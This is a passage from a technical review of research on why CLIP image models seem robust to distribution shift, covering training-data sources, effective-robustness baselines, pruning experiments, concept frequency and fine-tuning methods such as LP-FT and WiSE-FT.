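Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a theory similar to the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues. In that earlier model, the slope of the line did not depend on the training data. Here, each dataset has a direction that best separates its two classes: θ for the training data, θ₁ for the ID test set and θ₂ for the OOD test set. With ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the ratios of signal to noise in the two test sets, the line is approximately

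Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = [ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ))] · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

The number of training examples and the noise added by the training algorithm affect both accuracies equally, so they cancel out of the slope. The slope still depends on the source of the data, because the source determines θ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the two test sets have equal signal-to-noise ratios, with θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A training source with direction (1, 0) gives a slope of 0.6. A source with direction (0.96, 0.28), which is closer to that of the OOD test set, gives a slope of 0.83. An equal mixture of the two sources has the average direction, (0.98, 0.14), and gives a slope of 0.71. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this theory the slope for a mixture always lies between the slopes for its parts.

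They conclude that sampling at random from every candidate source "does not result in a better dataset". The comparison doesn't support so general a conclusion, because the best single source varied by test set. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, so a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose the best source in advance. A mixture that is second-best everywhere might still have the highest average accuracy, or the highest accuracy on its worst test set.

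### What "diversity" could mean

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but they did not measure diversity. Their experiments show that changing the source of the training data can change robustness. Whether diversity explains this effect depends on how diversity is defined.

If diversity means the number of sources, the mixture experiments are evidence against diversity as the source of robustness. The six-source dataset had the most sources, yet on every shift a model trained on just one of the sources was more robust. Adding a source improves robustness to a given shift only if the new source is better for that shift than the data already in the mixture.

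Diversity could also mean variety within each class, such as the range of styles, backgrounds and viewpoints in which chairs appear. Such variety could plausibly improve robustness, because when chairs appear in kitchens, gardens and cartoons, the background is a poor clue to the label and learning a chair's shape helps a network more. A source can also be varied in one respect and narrow in another, which would explain why no source was best on every shift. A stock-image site, for example, may have many drawing styles but few cluttered bedrooms. Testing this definition would require varying the range of styles or backgrounds within each class while holding the source and the number of pictures fixed, which none of these experiments did.

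In the theory of Nguyen and colleagues, robustness depends on coverage, which is how well the training data match the OOD test set compared with the ID test set. Coverage depends on the test sets as well as the training data. For example, a collection of only sketches would cover ImageNet-Sketch well but have very little diversity. On this account, a diverse dataset helps because it is more likely to include images similar to those in a new shifted test set. One of OpenAI's results fits this account. Zero-shot CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a simple benchmark, compared with 99.75% for humans. OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. Researchers have tested coverage more directly by removing training images that resemble the test sets, as the next section describes.

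The experiments so far support the claim that the choice of training images affects effective robustness and that the best choice depends on the distribution shift. This is a narrower claim than "diversity causes robustness".

### The dispute over captions

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) found that captions do matter by comparing CLIP with SimCLR. Both use a contrastive loss, but SimCLR matches a picture with an altered copy of itself, while CLIP matches it with a caption. Santurkar and colleagues made the two methods as similar as possible by giving them the same pictures, image network and alterations to the pictures. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of 12 other datasets, covering subjects such as aircraft, flowers and food.

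The first experiments used COCO, a set of about 120,000 pictures, each with five careful captions written by paid workers. SimCLR averaged 56.0% on the other datasets and CLIP averaged 57.5%. Choosing one of a picture's five captions at random each time CLIP trained on it raised CLIP's average to 61.3%.

Captions posted online are less useful. With 100,000 pairs from YFCC, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced the YFCC captions with ones from an image-captioning model, CLIP's average rose to 54.8%, and to 58.8% with five such captions per picture. With the original captions, CLIP overtook SimCLR at about 500,000 pairs, while SimCLR improved little with more pictures. So captions can help a lot when they describe the picture well or when there are many of them, but can do harm otherwise.

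This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, because Santurkar and colleagues measured how useful a network's features are for new tasks, with new training for each task. They did not compare ID and OOD accuracy against a baseline fit. Better features could raise both accuracies and move a model up the line without lifting it above the line. Fang and colleagues allowed for this possibility, although adding captions changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point in their own experiments.

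Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) present a more direct challenge in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, because they tested models on ImageNet's natural shifts. They compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on labels found by searching the captions for class names. Both kinds of model learned from captions, but only CLIP used the full text. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP when trained on LAION and CC-12M, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

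If these differences are real, the training method can affect robustness even when the data source is the same, and Fang and colleagues were wrong to give it almost no role. But the results don't show a general advantage for CLIP's use of language, since the better method depended on the source. The YFCC result also differs from that of Fang and colleagues, whose classifier matched CLIP. This may be partly because their classifier first learned from all 14.8 million pictures without labels, whereas a search for class names discards most of the pictures.

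Feuer and colleagues also examined how the choice of images affects each method. The table gives results for models trained on about two million YFCC images. The average is over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Choice of pictures | Method | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CLIP | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| Caption contains a default ImageNet class name | CLIP | 14.8 | 8.7 |
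| Caption contains a default ImageNet class name | Classifier | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Caption contains a name from a revised list | CLIP | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| Caption contains a name from a revised list | Classifier | 15.1 | 8.4 |

Choosing pictures with the revised list doubled CLIP's average accuracy under shift, from 5.4% to 10.8%, but ImageNet accuracy also rose. A straight line through the lowest and highest of the five results predicts the other three to within 0.6 points, so most of the improvement could be movement along a single trend. These numbers are weak evidence that either the method or the choice of pictures creates effective robustness.

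Feuer and colleagues warn that trends among models with low accuracy may not continue at high accuracy, especially when the models use different loss functions. This warning also applies to the experiments of Fang and Nguyen. The OpenCLIP observation is some reassurance for comparisons among CLIP models, but not between CLIP and ordinary classifiers. To allow tests at higher accuracy, Feuer and colleagues built CaptionNet, a group of datasets with 100 ImageNet classes, on which both kinds of model can do well. They concluded from experiments on CaptionNet that the combination of loss function and data filtering matters much more for robustness than earlier work had shown, and that better captions can help.

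### Selecting training data

If robustness depends on the data source, developers may be able to improve it by choosing which images to keep. LAION's creators used an OpenAI CLIP model to compare each image in Common Crawl with its text, and discarded pairs whose cosine similarity was below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their theory, filtering with a more robust model raises the slope of the trend, at most to the slope of the filtering model. Some of LAION's robustness may therefore come from OpenAI's data. But Nguyen and colleagues could not check that the theorem's assumption holds in this case, because nobody had trained a comparable model on unfiltered Common Crawl pairs.

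Filtering by caption alone can also improve a dataset. Santurkar and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to recognise captions similar to COCO's and kept only the YFCC pairs that passed. For CLIP trained on 500,000 pairs, this filtering raised average accuracy on the 12 other datasets from 58.8% to 60.4%. The model became more useful in general, but its effective robustness did not necessarily improve.

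Differences between data sources persist in much larger models. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports that H/14, a model trained on about two billion LAION image-text pairs, was more accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP model on ImageNet (78.0% against 76.2%) and ImageNet-Sketch (66.6% against 60.2%). It was less accurate on ObjectNet (69.7% against 72.3%) and far less accurate on ImageNet-A (59.2% against 77.1%), so the two models can't be ranked on a single scale of robustness. They also differ in size and input resolution, so the training data may not be the whole cause.

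The benefit of more training compute may also depend on the data source. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, Cherti (2023) plotted error against training compute for models trained on LAION and for OpenAI's models. Average error on five shifted test sets was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.13 for the LAION models and −0.24 for OpenAI's. At those rates, ten times as much compute would reduce error by about 26% for the LAION models and 42% for OpenAI's.

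## Tests of whether CLIP is robust or has seen similar images

The experiments on CLIP's training data measured its effective robustness relative to its ImageNet accuracy, although most of CLIP's training images came from other sources. ImageNet accuracy may be the wrong baseline for a model trained on other data, in which case the measured gain is partly an artefact. Web training data may also include types of test image, such as sketches, that are new to an ImageNet classifier.

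### The choice of in-distribution test set

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ID test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line was higher almost everywhere, as Fang and colleagues had found. They then made a second ID test set from held-out YFCC pictures, labelled by searching the captions for class names. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on this second set, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

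The reversal happens because models tend to score lower on images from a source they did not train on. When ID accuracy is lower, the line predicts lower OOD accuracy, so the model's actual OOD accuracy looks better by comparison.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, one for each training source. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the baseline becomes a plane:

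logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Effective robustness is still actual OOD accuracy minus predicted OOD accuracy. As an invented example, suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.4. One model scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, and another scores the reverse. The plane predicts 54% OOD accuracy for both. If both score 54%, neither has any effective robustness relative to the plane, but the second model looks more robust on a plot that uses only ImageNet accuracy, and the first does on a plot that uses only YFCC accuracy.

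To fit such planes, Shi and colleagues trained models on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They first compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet. When they calculated effective robustness from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, the ImageNet-trained models averaged +3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2. When they used both ID accuracies, this average fell to +0.56. On CINIC-10, it fell from +2.77 to −0.52.

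The gains of CLIP models shrank in the same way. The table gives their average effective robustness in points.

| Training data | Shifted test set | ImageNet accuracy only | Both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNet-R | +3.44 | +1.07 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | +1.90 | +0.89 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | +3.32 | +1.27 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 |
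| LAION | ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 |

The middle column understates the original gap because Shi and colleagues fitted each single line to all the models together, not just to standard ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNet-R, the LAION models were about 9.5 points above the line and the ImageNet models about 9.5 points below it. Both groups were within a point of the plane.

The plane also predicted accuracy well for models that were not used to fit it. On ImageNet-Sketch, OpenCLIP models trained on LAION were 38.9 points above the single line but 1.3 points below the plane. On ImageNet-R, they were 39.8 points above the line and 7.5 points above the plane. This is stronger evidence than the improved fit, since adding a second predictor cannot worsen the fit to the models used to estimate it.

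Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. But the plane includes accuracy on held-out LAION pictures as ID accuracy, and because LAION contains many drawings, that accuracy probably reflects some skill with drawings. A CLIP model with zero effective robustness can therefore still be much more accurate on sketches than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, as long as the advantage is about what one would expect from the CLIP model's accuracy on its own kind of data.

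The method also requires knowing what data each model was trained on, so it does not apply directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private. It also assumes that the two ID sources are more similar to each other than to the shifted test set, which is doubtful when one of them contains sketches.

### Removing the pictures closest to the test sets

Researchers can more easily check whether a CLIP model has seen the test pictures, or close copies of them, if it was trained on LAION, which is public. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) searched a version of LAION with about 400 million pictures for each test picture's nearest neighbour. It measured similarity as the cosine between the vectors that a CLIP model assigns to two pictures. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had a near duplicate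 in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled up to 69% of sketches with a near duplicate, but only 35% of sketches with no similar counterpart.

That correlation could have another cause, since typical pictures of common objects may be both easier to classify and more numerous on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed pictures and retrained the model. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture z in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture x that was more similar to t than z was:

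delete x if s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z)

The experiment started with a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million pictures, to save computing power, and added ImageNet's training pictures to it. After pruning, the web data are no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after pruning for each test set.

| Test set | Pictures removed | Before | After |
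|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

The model trained on data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. For that accuracy, the trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model scored about 31 points above this prediction, compared with an effective robustness of roughly 36 points before pruning. Close copies of the test pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

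Training images similar to the test sets still matter in large numbers. A CLIP model trained on only the 100 million LAION images closest to six ImageNet test sets performed about as well as one trained on all 200 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point out that their pruning left many sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects.

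### Removing whole styles

Much of the same group then removed the drawings altogether. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, divided pictures into natural images, which keep fine texture, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified texture. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers on most of these, and set them strictly enough to be right about 98% of the time when they assigned a picture to either class. Applied to the 200 million deduplicated pictures, the classifiers produced two new training sets:

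- LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images
- LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

The remaining 64% were too ambiguous for the strict setting. At least 7.9% of the web pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the classifiers to clean the test sets. ImageNet-R, for example, contains some ordinary photographs.

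They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives their average accuracy in percent on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
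| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them. The number of training pictures can't explain this, because it was the same in every row. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each training set, but a shortage of relevant objects should also have lowered accuracy on natural images, which did not fall. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

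Removing renditions from the training data affected effective robustness differently depending on the shift. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the ImageNet trend than models whose training data included renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they had about as much effective robustness as other LAION models. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but not its advantage on photographs. Models trained only on LAION-Rendition did well on renditions but had limited results on natural images.

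### How both results can be right

The 2023 experiment suggests that CLIP's advantage on sketches survives the removal of similar pictures, while the 2024 experiment suggests that most of this advantage depends on having seen renditions. The results differ because the 2023 pruning removed the sketches most like the test pictures but left millions of other renditions from which the models could learn what drawings look like. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their style classifiers on the pruned 2023 data, they found that at least 6.4% of the pictures, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. In the 2024 experiment, 13 million renditions were enough to more than double accuracy on renditions.

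Both results make sense if CLIP can recognise a new sketch of a violin after seeing many violins and many sketches, but does much worse if it has seen only photographs. The later paper presents itself as a direct challenge to the earlier one. It challenges the interpretation that CLIP had learned features general enough to carry over to a new style, but the earlier measurements are still valid.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with tighter control over styles and object classes. They trained CLIP models on photographs with captions, added pictures in other styles, and kept the training sets comparable in size. They then tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes:

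| Training pictures | Accuracy on the sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches from the test collection | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the tested group | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3 |

A wider range of styles closed about two-fifths of the gap between the first and last rows. This is better evidence that diversity is a cause than the earlier comparisons of data sources, because Kempf and colleagues varied the range of styles on purpose. When they added styles one at a time, some raised accuracy a lot and others slightly lowered it. On Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings, even the most varied training data did not produce good results. Kempf and colleagues found that the models processed these drawings with features that had little in common with those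 for other styles.

The third row surprisingly shows that training on some sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising others. The extra sketches showed classes that were also possible answers in the test, and Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with only those classes, a spurious correlation. When they used sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This fits the explanation of the 2023 result, because sketches of other objects helped the model recognise sketches of objects it had seen only in other styles.

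### Rare objects and new combinations

A test picture can also be unfamiliar because of what it shows. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in five large training sets. They counted a training picture only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the image. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

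accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

If b were 10 points, a gain of 10 points would take ten times as many pictures of the concept, and a gain of 20 points a hundred times as many. The trend held across model designs and training sets. It also held, at lower overall accuracy, after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION pictures most similar to the test sets, so close copies don't fully explain it. They conclude that CLIP succeeds on "zero-shot" tasks mostly because the concepts are common in its training data, which may include thousands of pictures of the same objects.

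Udandarao and colleagues then built "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 pictures covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Some of that gap may come from difficulty rather than rarity, since telling one kind of snake or bird from another is hard even with plenty of examples. The gap was smaller for larger models, with each extra point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

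Adding another web source may not help much with rare concepts, because the same concepts tend to be rare across web collections. Across four training sets with different collection methods, the correlations between concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. A dataset can therefore have many sources and a wide range of styles but still contain very few images of some concepts, such as wormsnakes.

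CLIP does better when the objects are familiar and only their combination is new. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test examples whose objects had all appeared in a model's training data but never all together. They asked models to find the picture that matched a caption, and the caption that matched a picture. In the first task, CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on known ones, and in the second it did only slightly worse. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

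f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training pictures and another in a hundred, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects that appear in 10,000 pictures each. A single rare object can therefore lower performance on the combination.

The test probably counts some combinations as new when they are not. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if the training caption mentioned it, and captions often leave out background objects. By this standard, 89% to 98% of the examples in the second task were new combinations, which seems too high for everyday scenes. In the first task, the share was 17% to 44%.

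### What "out-of-distribution" can mean for a web-trained model

Researchers could treat ImageNet-Sketch as out-of-distribution for ImageNet classifiers because ImageNet's training set contains few drawings. The same 50,000 sketches are far from the training data of a model trained on LAION-Natural but close to that of a model trained on all of LAION. Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the training data and on what counts as similar, which could be the same picture, style, object or combination of objects. CLIP does well even when its training data lacks close copies of the test pictures, and apparently also when it lacks the same combinations of objects. It does much worse when the training data lacks the style of the test pictures, and worse on rare objects.

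One way to find unfamiliar pictures is to make them. ImageNet-C applies alterations such as blur and noise to ImageNet's test pictures, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar damage in LAION. They designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to pictures from 16 broad classes:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
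- Glitched shifts strips of the picture and its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures.
- Stickers pastes patches of other pictures over it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

The new pictures were farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of distance between sets of images. Li and colleagues also cite models' lower accuracy as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. That argument is weaker, because covering an object with stickers makes it harder to recognise even if stickers are familiar.

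A large model pretrained on LAION labelled 99.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly. On the distorted pictures, its accuracy ranged from 24.6% with stickers to 88.2% with the luminance checkerboard. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same distortions, those two scores rose to 67.4% and 97.8%, which means that much of the initial drop came from unfamiliarity with the distortions rather than missing information. However, the best models already compared well with people. Li and colleagues showed the pictures to 19 people for 2.5 seconds each. The best model did about as well as the best person on mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, and clearly better on the other three kinds.

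This is the best evidence here that models trained on web-scale data can handle some kinds of images that the web lacks. It does not show how much of that ability comes from web data, since the models also differed in size and design. The comparison with people is also biased towards the models, because it sets the best of 58 models against a group of 19 people.

Another approach is to use models to identify unfamiliar pictures. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that researchers can't define out-of-distribution data for web-trained models by listing unseen categories, because the training data have no fixed list of categories and are often secret. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well everyday pictures matched the names of objects in them, and treated poor matches, typically objects in the background or in an unusual form, as out-of-distribution. They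 then tested newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Most were 20–30% less accurate on examples that both CLIP and BLIP-2 scored as poor matches than on ordinary examples. But this approach has the same weakness as ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a particular network failed to recognise. A small or half-hidden car may get a poor match because it is hard to see, even if the training data contain millions of small cars.

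For many uses, the reason for CLIP's accuracy on sketches doesn't matter. A developer who needs to classify drawings will do better with a model trained on drawings, and effective robustness relative to ImageNet helps to identify such a model. But a high score on ImageNet-R may only reflect the many paintings and cartoons on the web, so a developer whose pictures come from a new scientific instrument needs to test the model on those pictures, or at least on another kind of picture that its training data are known to lack.

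## Fine-tuning experiments: how much of the robustness survives

Zero-shot robustness is of little use on a task where zero-shot accuracy is low. For example, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, had a macro F1 of only 11.0 on WILDS wildlife photos from new cameras. Fine-tuning raised it to 35.6. Developers who fine-tune for this reason need to know how much robustness remains.

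### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (a larger version with about 14 million pictures) or JFT (Google's private collection of 300 million pictures) and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data.

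The pretrained networks rose above the accuracy line, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell back towards it. They ended on the line on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 but kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never rose much above the line. This pattern changed little with the learning rate, the loss function, or whether the whole network or only its last layer was trained.

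As effective robustness disappeared, ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. A developer who stopped fine-tuning when effective robustness peaked would therefore have a model with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both test sets.

The peak got higher as Andreassen and colleagues pretrained on larger random samples of JFT, then levelled off, perhaps because they kept the number of training steps fixed. In earlier surveys, the size of a sample from the ID training set had no such effect, so quantity seems to matter only when the data come from another source. The peak was also highest for JFT, lower for ImageNet-21k, and lowest for ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues attribute this to size and diversity, but the three datasets differ in both, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity.

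The fine-tuning experiments also tested Mania and Sra's hypothesis that robust models succeed on different images from ordinary ones. Every ordinary model in the collection mislabelled the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT network, at its peak, got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. After full fine-tuning, the JFT network's errors resembled those of ordinary models again. A fine-tuned CLIP model still made unusual errors but had almost no effective robustness, so making unusual errors is not enough to make a model effectively robust.

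Attempts to preserve the robustness during fine-tuning failed. One attempt mixed ImageNet images into fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 to preserve the network's performance on its original task. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without these images, but only to 63% with them. Effective robustness was no higher with them, so retaining most of the accuracy on the pretraining task was not enough to preserve it.

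### Pretraining data and the wildlife photos

The robustness benefit of pretraining survives fine-tuning on some tasks. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photos. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, these networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On wildlife photos, they followed a different and more robust line, which also depended on how strongly fine-tuning penalised large weights. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a network cope with new camera positions, which would help less with satellite images because they are all taken from directly above.

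In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the wildlife photos to test which properties of the pretraining data affect robustness. They pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos, then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photos. For each version, they fitted a line to the ID and OOD scores.

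| What changed in pretraining | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Number of pictures | More pictures helped. 25,000 gave a clear gain, but 5,000 gave almost none. |
| Detail of the labels | Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 cost little, and merging them into 17 cost more. Even five classes were better than no pretraining. |
| Subject of the classes | Classes of objects worked as well as classes of animals. |
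| Number of classes, with the total number of pictures fixed | No effect from having four times as many classes. |
| Variety within each class, with the total fixed | No effect from drawing on 4, 8 or 12 subclasses. |
| Source | ImageNet and iNaturalist gave similar results. Computer-drawn fractals helped much less. |

The quantity of pretraining data had the largest effect on robustness, and the level of detail in the labels had a smaller effect. Pretraining on photos of objects worked about as well as pretraining on photos of animals, which is surprising because the wildlife task contains only animals. Unlabeled animals in the object photos probably don't explain this, since only 1.1% of a checked sample of ImageNet pictures had both an object and an animal label. Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as real photos when there were 150,000 of each, but slightly less well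 at one million.

This tests variety within classes more directly than the comparisons of CLIP's data sources do, and it showed no benefit. But the subclasses were groups such as dog breeds, not different styles or backgrounds. Kempf and colleagues found that a wider range of styles did help CLIP recognise sketches. Variety may help mainly when it covers the kind of change the test introduces, and more dog breeds do little to prepare a network for a new camera angle.

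More pretraining data also seems to help only up to a point. After fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on up to 400 million images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Robustness measured on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 had declined during fine-tuning, but Ramanujan and colleagues did not see this decline on the wildlife photos. They leave open which property of a task determines whether the advantage of pretraining survives.

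### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole network with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning had higher in-distribution accuracy than linear probing (85.1% vs. 82.9%) but lower accuracy under shift (59.3% vs. 66.2%). Full fine-tuning did better under shift only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets most like their training data.

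Their explanation uses a simplified network. A matrix B turns an input x into features, and a last layer v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. For squared error on a training example with correct answer y, the gradient with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ

The update changes B only along directions present in the training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features for u do not change. The last layer adjusts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

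Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the model predicts v times the feature. Every training example has x₂ = 0. Linear probing sets v to 2, which gives the correct answer for every input. Full fine-tuning that starts with v = 0 changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁. With very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂. Predictions on the training examples are still correct, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets a prediction of 1.25 instead of 2.

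This suggests a simple remedy, called LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, the error on the training data is already zero after the first stage, so the second stage changes nothing. In the experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, better than either method alone.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. They proved that, in the simplified setting, full fine-tuning has some OOD error at every moment of training, even when the pretrained features are perfect, so stopping early can't eliminate that error. In real networks, even when they chose the stopping point using OOD test accuracy, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167, a small difference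 in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved both by less than a tenth as much.

But feature distortion can't fully explain the lost robustness. Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness disappear on ImageNetV2 even when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features intact. Distortion better explains the drops in accuracy on large shifts, such as from photographs to renditions.

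### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed an even simpler remedy, WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a zero-shot model as usual and then average each of its weights with the corresponding weight from before fine-tuning:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ are the zero-shot weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a developer has no better information.

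The table gives their results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model, in percent. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The last column gives the model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points, calculated from the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted (slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896 on the logit scale).

| Model | ImageNet | Average under shift | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
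|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Last layer trained | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | +1.8 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 but removed all of the effective robustness there. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 89.0% to 79.8%. The averaged model was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets, but on ImageNetV2 it kept only about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. That estimate is rough because it extends the line beyond the most accurate ordinary models used to fit it.

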